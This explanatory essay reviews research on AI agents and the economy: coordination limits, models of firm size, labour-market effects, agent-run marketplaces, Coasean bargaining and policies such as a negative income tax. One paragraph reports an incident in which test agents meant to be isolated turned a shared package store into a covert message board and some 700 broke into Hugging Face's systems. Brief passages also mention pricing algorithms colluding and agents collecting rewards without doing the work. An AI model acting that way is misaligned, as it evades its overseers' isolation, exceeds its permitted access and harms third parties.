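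In December 2025, Kim and colleagues found that adding agents lowered performance by 39–70% on sequential planning, where each step depends on the one before. In swarms without a coordinator, early errors grew by up to 17.2 times. Sequential planning is close to the worst case for any team, because its members can't work on different steps at the same time. In June 2026, Bertalanič and Fortuna described an AI version of the Ringelmann effect, the finding that people pulling on a rope each pull less hard as the group grows. Imas and colleagues summarize this study and Ord's as showing that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer.

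The evidence from autumn 2026 is more mixed. OpenAI has run thousands of agents at once on open mathematical problems, but its researcher Noam Brown said in a September interview that getting them to coordinate was still difficult. In training, agents easily end up working separately instead of dividing up the work. According to Imas and colleagues, Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and far more to single agents' ability to work on long problems.

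This supports the claim that AI coordinates poorly, but it also suggests that AI may not need to coordinate well. If one agent can carry a project through alone, it has no handovers to get wrong. AI that works well for an hour but badly for a week would have little economic effect, however good its teamwork. The model does not include this endurance as a separate factor, yet several of the results that Imas and colleagues collect fit an explanation based on endurance at least as well as theirs. On tests built by the company Mercor, models scored 67% on one-shot professional tasks but 24% on work with many steps. In research engineering, AI scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high on projects of 32 to 48 hours. These results date from 2024 to January 2026, and agents have become much better at long tasks since then.

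An incident in July 2026 is even harder to classify. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. The agents found a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board, where they exchanged 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how their work would be graded. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues cite this as a breakdown, because the agents were not doing their assigned tasks. But hundreds of agents also carried out a joint operation without being asked to form a team. A single coordination score can't show both that they communicated well and that they pursued the wrong goal.

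People who follow the technology also disagree. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, says he was wrong to expect that people would have to design teams of agents as carefully as they would build a company, because AI can learn to organise work too. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that swarms will make AI dramatically more capable. Mollick bases his view on using the tools rather than measuring them. If he is right, though, coordination is improving so fast that failure rates from 2025 are a poor guide to the end of 2026.

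### The test of 100 people

The other half of the explanation is that people are good at different things and firms can combine their skills. The most direct evidence is the group's own test of 100 people. According to 新智元, it covered mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics. A person's score in one subject barely predicted their score in another. A news report is weak evidence for the 32% advantage of complementary pairs, and the main text of *Organizing Intelligence* doesn't mention the test.

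The lack of correlation is surprising, because psychologists have found for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The 100 people may have been unusually similar in general ability, or the tests may have been too short to measure each skill reliably.

If the tests were short, that would also affect the 32%. Suppose everybody guesses every answer on a mathematics quiz and a science quiz. Some people will get lucky in mathematics and others in science, so pairing them afterwards would produce teams that look strong in both subjects. The advantage would disappear on a second pair of quizzes. To avoid this problem, the researchers would need to choose the pairs on one set of questions and score them on another.

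The 32% is also much better evidence about firms if the pairs answered together than if the researchers calculated each pair's result by assigning each subject to the partner who was stronger in it. A calculated figure is what perfect cooperation would achieve, and real partners would lose some of it in arguments over who knew best.

This test compares two groups of people, so it can't measure how uneven AI's own skills are or how much the weak spots of different models overlap. Whether human teams can beat AI depends on both.

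### Jobs, pay and start-ups

Studies of the labour market have found small effects overall and larger ones at the start of people's careers. According to a summary by Imas and colleagues, Yotzov and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots had barely changed total earnings or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that workers' pay rose by only 3–7% of the value of the time they saved. On those figures, someone who earns £30,000 and saves a tenth of their working time, worth £3,000, gets a rise of £90 to £210. This evidence predates the wide use of AI agents, so it doesn't show what happens when software can do a job rather than help a person do it.

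Junior workers in occupations exposed to AI have fared worse. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used American résumés and job advertisements, and Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) used differences in exposure between occupations. Together, these studies and one by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2025, revised a year later) estimate that junior employment fell by 7.7–19%, mainly because firms hired fewer people, and that starting pay fell by 4.2%. Senior workers' jobs and pay held steady or improved.

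Imas and colleagues explain this by how close a worker's abilities are to the AI's. Junior workers' abilities are closest, so their pay suffers first, while senior workers remain better than AI at coordination. This can happen even if AI raises junior workers' productivity the most, because a firm compares their work with what another copy of the AI would add.

But the numbers don't fit one of the group's main conclusions very well. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment, and here employment has fallen by more than pay. Employers may find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to advertise it at a lower salary, a friction the model leaves out. Or junior workers may already earn little more than they could get elsewhere. In that case the model predicts job losses first, so it would be consistent with this result.

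The history of telephone operators fits the prediction better. Imas told Patel that automatic exchanges took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace American operators, although the technology already existed. Most operators found other work, but it paid less and was often below their abilities.

On firm size, Imas and colleagues cite Kim and Koning (2026) and Ewens and Giroud (2025). Start-ups built around AI have 25% fewer staff than other start-ups of the same age. Their proportions of entry-level workers and managers are about 15% lower, and they have fewer layers of management. Imas and colleagues take this as a sign that firms are getting smaller, as the model predicts when AI is skilled but coordinates poorly.

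This doesn't follow, because a firm's size in the model includes its AI copies. If an ordinary start-up has 100 people, a comparable AI-native one has 75. Adding 10 AI agents would bring its size to 85, smaller than the ordinary start-up, while adding 50 would bring it to 125, which is larger. The founders of AI-native firms may also differ from other founders in ways that reduce the number of people they employ, such as choosing products that need few staff.

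Experiments on teamwork are also ambiguous. In a field experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) found that one person with AI produced work as good as two people's without it. Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) found that software developers with AI worked in smaller groups. Both results suggest that AI can provide some of what a colleague used to. That could make firms smaller, but it also weakens the claim that people need each other's complementary skills, because a coder who can get decent writing from AI needs a writer less.

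The clearest disruption has been on online freelancing platforms. Hui and colleagues (2024) and Demirci and colleagues (2025) found that jobs and earnings there fell after the arrival of generative AI, and that the remaining advertisements were for more complex work. The model predicts that AI will replace freelancers first, because they mostly work alone, without a team whose combined skills could protect them. This is the best match between the model and the data, but the slow-adoption explanation predicts the same result, because a client can stop hiring a freelancer overnight, while a company needs months or years to reorganise a department.

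### What the model assumes

The results depend heavily on the assumption that an AI copy costs 1 however many firms want one. If demand for minimal AGI pushed that cost up to 1.5, a unit would cost all-AI firms 0.303 to make, slightly more than buyers would pay, so those firms would disappear. Two human specialists, a coder and a writer, could still make about 53 units by working with five AI copies. After paying for the copies, they would have about 4.2 each, slightly more than they earned before AI arrived. The same AI can cut specialists' pay by 30% or leave it slightly higher, depending on the price of computing. Restrepo ties wages to what computing is worth in other uses, which helps explain why the price of computing might rise.

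The assumption that nobody makes a profit also matters. Suppose one company controlled the supply of this AI and still paid 1 to run each copy. In the example, buyers take more as the price falls below 0.3, and the company would earn the most by charging firms about 1.24 a copy. Specialists' pay would then fall by 13%, less than half as much as under competition. Buyers would pay more for everything, and the company would keep the difference. So a measured fall in wages would depend on competition between AI companies as well as on what AI can do.

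The model also fixes people's skills, so a coder in the example can never learn to write better. If one coder raised their writing score from 1 to 3, their pay alongside minimal AGI would rise from 2.90 to about 3.49, recovering almost half of the pay they had lost to AI. Real workers retrain, and AI may help teach them, though AI's skills are rising too.

Treating coordination as one number for each worker is probably the most serious simplification. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates agents working on projects in which some steps can't start until others finish. For example, 12 agents would finish a project of 12 independent one-hour steps in one hour, but if each step needed the result of the one before, they would take 12 hours, the same as one agent. The agents are equally good at working together in both cases, but the measured γ is 1 in the first project and 0 in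 the second. An AI might therefore pass the model's threshold in one industry and fall far short in another.

How researchers measure success also matters. Chai scores each run by both the share of steps finished and the best result among them. A hundred agents that each try a different wing design will cover far more designs than one agent, but their best design may be only a little better than what ten agents would have found.

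The model assumes that every copy of the AI is the same. Another essay from the DeepMind Institute takes almost the opposite view of where AI is heading. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can together do more than any one AI model. If this is right, AI could overtake human teams sooner than the economic model implies.

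Finally, the model leaves out new products, growth in the supply of computing, and politics. Imas told Patel that his and Trammell's models also leave out politics, and cited Andy Hall's observation that a 2% rise in unemployment completely changes the political mood. In one of the model's cases, 12 of 14 people lose their jobs at once. A government that saw this coming would probably tax AI, restrict it, or pay firms to keep their staff, and any of these would change the result.

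### Could another model fit the same facts?

Several other models could also explain the evidence. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, has published a model without the coordination threshold, in which AI automates a growing share of office work and the people it displaces look for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. Small effects in 2026 are easy to explain on this view, because AI has taken over only a small share of the work so far.

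The standard task model can explain the trouble facing junior workers, since they do more of the routine tasks that AI does well. It is also a special case of the Google DeepMind group's model, so any evidence for it supports both. If wages move towards the cost of computing, that will support Restrepo's theory as much as the group's.

The group's model can also fit opposite findings. With minimal AGI, coordinators lose a larger part of their pay than specialists. With supercompetent AI, they lose a smaller part and end up earning more. AI-native start-ups employ proportionally fewer managers, which fits the first case. But Imas and colleagues report that demand for experienced managers is steady or rising, which fits the second. Today's AI is better than experts at some tasks and worse at others, so it isn't clear which case applies. Researchers can choose the case that matches the result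 unless they measure AI's competence and coordination before looking at what happens to managers.

So the evidence is compatible with the model but does little to favour it over its rivals. A sharper test would be whether good coordination is worth more in bigger firms, as the model predicts. By the example's formula, the same lead over AI in coordination should earn a worker a premium about 2.2 times as large in a firm of 100 people and copies as in a firm of seven. The standard task model predicts no such difference, because it gives firm size no effect. Large companies already pay their managers well for other reasons, so researchers would have to check whether the gap between large and small firms widens as they take on more AI.

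### The data that would help

Imas and colleagues want AI benchmarks to measure teams as well as individual agents. A tester would run 1, 10 and 100 identical copies of a model, give each copy the same amount of computing, and record how output grew. Repeating this for each new generation of models, with total computing held constant, would show whether γ was approaching 1. If γ rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in two generations, the giant firm would seem much more plausible. Chai's simulations suggest that testers should use several kinds of project, because an average could hide an industry where AI had already passed the threshold.

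They also want statistics on firms to count rented AI alongside staff and to track each firm's spending on both over time. This would show whether AI-native start-ups are really smaller or have just replaced people with software. The companies that sell AI, including Google, already know much about what their customers spend on it.

Data on all the firms in an industry would show where jobs were disappearing. If existing firms were slowly reducing their share of human workers, the model would predict gradual job losses. If firms made up almost entirely of AI were taking customers from firms made up of people, it would predict that many jobs could disappear at once when the human firms stopped being profitable. Until then, national employment figures could look the same in both cases.

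Records that include workers' skills and follow them between employers would help to separate the direct effect of AI on pay from the effect of reorganisation. If a good coordinator's pay rose after a move to a firm with more AI, while similar people who stayed in unchanged firms earned less, that would be evidence that reorganisation was offsetting the direct effect. The records would also show which workers were losing most.

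Even the basic data on what people do at work is out of date. Imas told Patel that O*NET, the American database of the tasks in each occupation, is rarely updated and "super low quality". Economists often use it to decide which jobs are exposed to AI, so its errors carry over into studies of who is losing work. A better version would show which tasks workers in a job had stopped doing and which they had taken on instead.

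## How would markets work if AI agents did the buying and selling?

In the group's model of firms, AI makes things and buyers' behavior stays the same. But AI agents can also shop, sell and haggle for their users. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen if software did most of the trading. The team is mainly from Google DeepMind and includes Julian Jacobs, who later wrote the policy essay with Imas.

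In one of their examples, two people's assistants are booking holidays and want the same room for the same night. One assistant gives up the room in exchange for virtual currency, which it can spend later on something its own user cares about more. People rarely make such deals with strangers, because finding each other and agreeing on a price would take longer than choosing another hotel.

### By accident or by design

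Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked markets like this a "sandbox economy". They classify these economies by how they start and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily the sandbox and the human economy affect each other.

| | Open to the human economy | Largely sealed off |
|---|---|---|
| **Arises by accident** | Personal assistants book hotels and haggle with sellers in ordinary markets | Agents pay each other in credits that people find hard to use |
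| **Built on purpose** | A city lets agents manage its delivery vehicles in a supervised trial | Agents trade with test money before regulators let them into a high-risk industry |

They expect the top-left case unless somebody intervenes. They accept that the agents would then simply be taking part in the ordinary economy, which makes "sandbox" a slightly misleading word. A completely sealed market would be useless because nobody could use it to get a hotel room. The choice is how much to separate the agents' market from the ordinary economy, and no single company or government can make it alone. Separation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

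The main argument for separating agents' markets from the human economy is the speed at which agents trade. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made the fall worse. If agents used their own currency, with limits on exchanging it for dollars, a similar crash among them might do less damage to people's savings. Tomašev and colleagues also warn of "agent traps", web pages that trick an agent into spending its user's money or revealing private information. People couldn't check every transaction, so the researchers propose that AI monitors flag suspicious trades, a second automated layer freeze them, and human experts decide only the hardest cases.

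One proposal for making the market fairer is based on an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would get the same amount of agent currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing time. Suppose Ana and Ben start with 100 credits each. Ana's agent spends 70 on a fast computing slot and keeps 30, while Ben's spends 40 on a slower slot and keeps 60. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if neither would rather have the other's slot and leftover credits.

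They would also let public bodies pay agents for progress on large problems such as climate change, an arrangement they call a "mission economy". An agent might collect the reward without doing the work if the public body measures progress poorly.

The auction's obvious weakness is that agents with equal budgets may not be equally good at bidding. If Ana's agent is better, it will get more for the same 100 credits.

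### What happened when agents traded real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market, run in December 2025, that comes close to testing this. 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

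The researchers ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so people with the weaker agent lost roughly an eighth of the price on each trade, even though everyone had the same budget. The same broken bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

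Anthropic also concluded that people with the weaker agent didn't notice, and they did rate their deals as equally fair. But of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them. With so few people, that split could be chance or a real preference for the better deals.

### Whose preferences does an agent serve?

One of the agents bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste exactly, but an interview of under ten minutes can't cover everything relevant to a purchase. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare an agent's instructions to a contract, which can never cover every situation. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Koh is the economist who later co-wrote the group's model of firms.

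If thousands of agents misjudge their users slightly and in different ways, the errors may roughly cancel out, and prices will still reflect what people want. But if most of the agents run on the same model and it favours one marketplace, the errors add up, and producers end up responding to the model's bias.

In a longer draft, Hadfield and Koh describe a result by the economist Annie Liang about finding a good match, such as a partner. An AI "clone" of a person could search through an unlimited number of other people's clones. But if a good match depends on enough traits, even small errors in the clones make this search worse than meeting just two people. The result concerns a theoretical limit, but it suggests that agents will be more useful for buying printer paper than for choosing a business partner.

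Agents may also trade when they would do better not to. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates a market in which sellers know more than buyers, as a mechanic knows more than a car owner, and compares it with a 2011 experiment on people. The agents generally traded more than people did, and their trade was much more concentrated. Some buyers kept approaching sellers even though they would have earned more by not trading, and some sellers instructed to value efficiency lost money.

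### Collusion and hard bargaining

Sellers' agents could raise prices without any person telling them to collude. According to Hadfield and Koh, independent pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level in laboratory experiments, and a study of German petrol stations found evidence of the same effect in a real market. One explanation is that the algorithms stop experimenting too early. An algorithm cuts its price, its rival does the same, both earn less, and the first algorithm never tries a cut again. Competition authorities usually look for an agreement between firms, but these firms may not have made one. A company that sells agents to competing shops could profit by offering ones that keep prices high.

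Bargaining raises a different problem. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that you can get a better deal by sending a negotiator who is less keen to reach one than you are. A person with exactly the right amount of stubbornness is hard to find, but a user could in principle give an AI agent any preferences. Suppose a seller would accept £40 for a bike and a buyer would pay £80. If the seller's agent won't take less than £70 and the buyer's won't pay more than £50, there is no sale, and the two people miss out on £40 of combined gains.

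Project Deal found no sign of this. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. This is mildly reassuring, though the participants were colleagues, and instructing an agent to be aggressive has a weaker effect than training it to be stubborn.

Agents could also cooperate in ways people can't, because they might be able to read each other's code. Suppose two traders would each gain by cheating, whatever the other did. If both use a program that deals honestly only with an exact copy of itself, neither can gain by switching to a program that cheats.

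### Who answers for an agent's contracts?

According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), engineers have already built ways for an agent to reach a service, pay for it and prove its identity. But there is no standard way to decide which agent gets something that many agents want, a problem economists have long used auctions to solve.

Proving an agent's identity also doesn't settle who is liable for what it does. Companies have to register before they can sue or be sued, and Hadfield and Koh argue that AI agents will need something similar. One option is to register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does. But courts rarely hold people liable for things they couldn't have foreseen, and employers and clients are usually liable only for acts within the authority they gave. If someone tells an agent to "go make $1 million" and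 it sells counterfeit handbags, it isn't clear whether the agent had the authority to sell them.

The other option is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a company. People could then sue the agent itself, and a court could seize its assets. The agent would need enough assets to pay for the harm it might do, since otherwise its owner could keep the profits elsewhere and leave the victims with nothing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest holding a coordinated team of agents legally responsible as a single body, so that courts wouldn't have to work out which agent made the mistake.

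Reputation could partly take the place of courts, but only if an agent can't escape a bad record by returning under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues propose digital credentials. A marketplace would sign a record of a seller's completed sales, and the next buyer's agent would check the signature. For benefits meant for people, such as an equal starting budget, they would require proof that a unique person is behind each account, so that nobody could claim more than one share.

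Hadfield and Koh doubt that records should last forever. A permanent record could exclude an agent over one accidental breach, and buyers might all go to the few sellers with long histories.

A market also needs a way to check what agents say. One agent in Project Deal apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. *BazaarBench* (2026) tests agents' claims against records of who owns an item, its condition and what the agents have already promised.

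### Paying for noise

Neighbours rarely negotiate over noise, because talking to everyone would take more effort than most of the disputes are worth. Councils set a general rule instead, such as no loud music after 11 pm. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could make many of these negotiations almost free, so that people could replace blunt rules with deals. Krier works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute without regulation if bargaining were easy enough.

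Suppose late music at a bar costs each of its ten neighbours £20 in lost sleep, or £200 in total. The music brings the bar £300 in extra profit on a Saturday and £100 on a Tuesday. Banning late music therefore wastes £100 every Saturday, while allowing it wastes £100 every Tuesday.

If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the bar's agent can offer each of them £25 to allow music on Saturday. The music plays, each neighbour is £5 better off, and the bar keeps £50. On Tuesday the bar can't afford to pay them, so the night is quiet. If the bar has a right to make noise, the neighbours can offer it £150 to be quiet on Tuesday, but they can't offer enough on Saturday. The music plays on the same nights either way, and only the direction of payment changes.

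In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin asked Krier who would hold a right, such as the right to make noise or to have quiet, before any bargaining began. Krier would keep existing rules and let people bargain from there. If a bar had an 11 pm noise curfew, neighbours who wanted quiet before then would pay the bar, and the bar would pay them for permission to make noise later.

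This works less well if the neighbours are poor. They may want £20 each to put up with the noise but be able to spare only £5 each to stop it. After 11 pm on a Tuesday, the bar still can't afford to pay them, so the night is quiet. Before 11 pm, they can raise only £50, less than the bar's £100 profit, so the music plays. The initial assignment of the right therefore determines whether the neighbours can sleep, as well as who pays. Krier accepts this and calls the starting point "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", to be made through democratic politics. He would also settle some questions by giving everyone an equal vote, however much they could pay.

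Strategic behaviour is harder to deal with. If one neighbour demands £150 on Saturday, the bar would have to pay £330, so it gives up. Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each neighbour privately tells the software the least they would accept, the software makes the bar a single offer, and every neighbour receives the same payment. He argues that exaggerating would only risk losing the deal.

That isn't quite right if everyone has to agree. The common payment has to satisfy the neighbour who asks for the most, so anyone who said £29 instead of £20 would raise the payment to £29, and the bar would still accept. If one neighbour really needed £35, the bar would have to pay £350 in total, and the deal would fail even though £215 could have compensated everybody.

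Krier would also charge people a regular percentage of whatever price they name. At 5%, someone who named £150 would owe £7.50 a night, and someone who named £20 would owe £1. This would discourage bluffing, but the people who mind the noise most, such as the parents of a newborn, would pay the most.

Better computers may not solve this, because part of the difficulty of bargaining comes from people hiding what they want. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each keep private what the item is worth to them and can walk away, in general no bargaining rule can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. The problem would disappear if agents knew and honestly revealed what their users wanted, but each user would have a reason to choose an agent that bluffs.

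The bar might also have a better agent than its neighbours. Krier expects such differences to shrink over time, as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He would also give poorer people vouchers for agents. Project Deal suggests the differences were still large enough to matter in late 2025. Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that he didn't know how this would turn out, but thought people with weaker agents would still be better off than with none. Project Deal is weak evidence for that because, as Fradkin pointed out, people clearing out their homes may be happy just to get rid of things.

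Krier would leave courts, basic rights and protection from catastrophes such as engineered pandemics to the state rather than to markets, and he thinks people should keep some neighbourly habits that don't involve payment. Some friction is also useful. A reader commented under the essay that effort can show how much somebody wants something. AI has made it easy to send out hundreds of tailored job applications, so an employer learns less from receiving one.

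### Smaller firms or larger ones?

Easier bargaining would also affect firms, because a firm can buy work from outside instead of employing people to do it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to reduce the cost of searching, communicating and writing contracts, which would make outside work easier to buy. But better coordination inside firms, which would lift the Coasean ceiling, would favor keeping the work in-house.

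Suppose coordinating the first task inside a firm costs £1, the second £2 and so on, while buying any task from outside costs £60 in searching, haggling and checking. The firm does 60 tasks itself and buys the rest. If AI agents halve the cost of buying, it does only 30 itself. If AI halves the cost of coordinating each task inside the firm, it does 120. If both costs halve, it still does 60.

The Google DeepMind group's model includes only the costs inside the firm, so it can't account for firms that shrink because buying from others has become easier. Easier buying is another possible reason why start-ups built around AI have 25% fewer staff.

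Hadfield and Koh emphasise the forces that make firms larger. Like Imas and colleagues, they trace the limits on firm size to human weaknesses that AI need not share, including a dislike of work. They also cite a model by Koh and two co-authors in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few very large firms operating across many industries.

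The gains might be larger inside firms, because two agents in the same company can share everything they know, while agents from rival companies have secrets to protect. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that agents could cause congestion in markets. If sending a bid is free, a supplier may receive 10,000 bids and have to pay to have them sorted. But better credentials and contract rules would make it safer to buy from strangers, so whether firms or markets gain more may depend partly on law.

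The distinction between a firm and a market could become less clear, because a company could run a market among its own agents. Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute built such a market with 10 to 17 agents (John, 2026, *Building an Economy of AI Minds*). At each step of a problem, the agents bid virtual money for the chance to act. Agents that helped solve the problem earned money, and those that repeatedly failed to help could go broke and leave the market.

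On a set of maths problems, the agents' accuracy as a group rose from 15.9% to 57% with practice, compared with 51.9% for a single agent built on the same language model. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auction. The agents in the maths test all used one language model and differed mainly in their instructions. This suggests that copies of a model can form the kind of varied team that only people can form in the research group's economic model of firms.

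In a finance test reported in *Economy of Minds* (2026), specialist agents still won auctions often, even after the researchers added a generalist with access to all four available tools. The generalist's instructions had to cover so much that they became broad and cautious.

In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep running produced things, exchanged resources and negotiated, although they had no explicit economic instructions and no market designed for them. Language models learn from a great deal of writing about how people trade, which makes this behavior less surprising.

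The group beat a single agent by only about five percentage points in the Harvard maths test, and a group may use more computing. The researchers plan to compare a larger group, a stronger model and a single model that thinks for longer, all with the same computing budget.

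## What policies does the group recommend, and how strong is the case for them?

The group's model of firms does not include a government, but *Economic Policy for AGI* considers what one could do if pay fell or jobs disappeared. Jacobs and Imas recommend a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings, supported by targeted industrial policy (subsidies or public investment for chosen industries). They call this a phased, "least regret" strategy.

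Two documents share the title. The technical paper assesses 24 measures on labour, welfare and taxation under different degrees of disruption, from mild friction in the job market to a theoretical end point with no human work. The essay covers eleven policies, to which Jacobs and Imas apply four tests. They ask how much control people would keep over their lives and their government (agency and democratic empowerment), whether people could live decently and get through shocks (welfare and resilience), whether a government could pass and run the policy (feasibility), and whether the policy would still work if AI developed differently than expected (durability).

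A policy can do well on one test and badly on another. A monthly payment can reach people quickly, but it leaves them dependent on whoever is in power. Shares in companies would make people more independent, but it could take decades to build up enough to live on.

### Scores from AI agents

Jacobs and Imas used an automated method with several AI agents to assess the 24 measures. One advantage is scale, since applying four tests to 24 measures would take 96 judgements per scenario, or 480 for five. AI agents can follow the same instructions throughout, whereas a panel of economists might tire or change its standards halfway through. The agents can also repeat the exercise when new evidence comes in.

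But language models learn from what people have written, so their scores probably reflect what economists and commentators already think of a policy. The scores are useful as a summary of opinion, but nobody has evidence on how a negative income tax performs in an economy without human work, and adding agents doesn't create any. If the agents all run on one model, their agreement is also weak support for a policy, because they share blind spots.

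A comparison with human experts would help, but the paper's abstract doesn't mention one. Economists could score a sample of the measures without seeing the AI's answers. Even a close match would show only that AI can stand in for a panel of experts, who could also be wrong. The researchers could also repeat the evaluation with other companies' models.

### What "least regret" means

In decision theory, a policy's regret in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best policy for that scenario. A cautious government can choose the policy whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest. The scores in this example are invented.

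| Policy | Score under mild disruption | Score under severe disruption | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 80 | 10 | 75 |
| Universal basic income | 50 | 85 | 30 |
| Negative income tax | 70 | 65 | 20 |

The negative income tax scores within 20 points of the best policy in both scenarios, though it isn't the best in either. That is a good reason to choose it if nobody knows which scenario will occur.

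The result is sensitive to the scores, though. If the negative income tax scored 50 instead of 65 under severe disruption, its largest regret would be 35, and the universal basic income would rank first.

The choice also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the government also considers giving everyone company shares, which score 10 under mild disruption and 100 under severe disruption. It wouldn't choose the shares, because their largest regret is 70. But they raise the best score under severe disruption from 85 to 100, so the largest regret of the negative income tax rises to 35, while that of the universal basic income stays at 30. The government would now choose the universal basic income, although the scores of both policies are the same as before. If Jacobs and Imas calculate regret this way, the policy that ranks first could depend on whether they compare 24 measures or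 eleven.

### How a negative income tax works

A negative income tax guarantees everyone a minimum and withdraws it gradually as they earn:

payment = guarantee − withdrawal rate × earnings.

With a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50 cents per dollar, the payment reaches zero at earnings of $24,000.

| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
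| $20,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |

People are always better off if they earn more, but below $24,000 they keep only half of each extra dollar. If they also pay 15% in other taxes, they keep 35 cents. Withdrawing 25 cents per dollar instead of 50 would reward work better, but people earning up to $48,000 would then receive payments, so the scheme would cost much more.

The main advantage of a negative income tax is speed. Imas told Patel that it provides insurance from the day it becomes law. Someone who loses a $30,000 job gets $12,000 a year, and no official has to decide whether AI caused the job loss.

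This negative income tax fits less well with the group's prediction that AI will affect wages before employment. In the 14-person economy, minimal AGI cuts specialists' pay by 30%. A specialist earning $60,000 would drop to $42,000 and get nothing from the tax. Wage insurance, which covers part of the gap between an old wage and a new one, would do better. If it covered half, this worker would get $9,000 a year.

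*A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* calls the evidence for wage insurance promising. It cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If AI follows that pattern, governments would need to have wage insurance in place before a recession starts.

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whatever they earn. At $12,000, the person earning $10,000 gets the full $12,000 instead of $7,000. But if the government funds it with a 50% tax on all earnings, that person pays $5,000 in tax and ends up with $17,000, the same as under the negative income tax. For anyone earning under $24,000, the two schemes differ only in how they are administered. Above that, people still pay the 50% tax under the universal basic income, while under the negative income tax the government can choose how to tax them.

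### Who pays when wages shrink?

Governments raise much of their money by taxing wages, which is a problem if AI reduces wages. In a group of 100 adults where 20 earn nothing, 20 earn $10,000 and 60 earn $60,000, the negative income tax costs $380,000 a year. The government could pay for it by taxing the wages of the higher earners, but that tax would raise less if some of them lost their jobs to AI.

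| Higher earners who lose their jobs | Cost of the scheme | Wages of the remaining higher earners | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $380,000 | $3.6 million | 11% |
| 30 | $740,000 | $1.8 million | 41% |
| 45 | $920,000 | $0.9 million | 102% |

Each lost job adds a claimant and removes a taxpayer, so the tax rate rises very quickly. By the last row, the government would have to take more than the remaining workers earn.

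The $2.7 million that the 45 people used to earn may still exist elsewhere. If AI does their work at almost no cost, that money goes to the owners of businesses and machines, and a 34% tax on it would pay for everything. The government would have to switch from taxing wages to taxing income from capital, or something else that grows with AI.

A tax on AI profits may not raise enough at first to support displaced workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a company with a monopoly on AI, whose profits grow gradually as the technology improves. Until AI is productive enough for a tax on those profits to cover the support, the government also has to tax workers whose jobs AI has made more valuable.

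### The messy middle

Molly Kinder, who has written about how AI could affect work, calls this kind of transition the "messy middle". Patel described it to Imas and Trammell as a period when AI puts many people out of work without creating enough wealth to compensate them.

Suppose a firm replaces a software engineer who earns $200,000 with AI that uses $190,000 of chips and electricity. The engineer loses $200,000 and the firm saves $10,000, so unless the engineer finds other work, there is little to redistribute. If the AI costs $20,000 instead, the firm saves $180,000, and a tax on those savings could replace most of the lost pay.

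Trammell thinks a messy middle is possible, but only under narrow conditions, because AI would have to be only slightly cheaper than people in every profession it took over. Imas also finds this hard to imagine, since new technology has always expanded what economies can produce. Patel added that an AI capable of replacing all software engineers could probably replace accountants and analysts too, so the total savings would be large.

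These are good reasons to expect the period to be short, but they depend on computing being cheap. If firms in every industry want computing at once, its price could stay close to the wages they used to pay.

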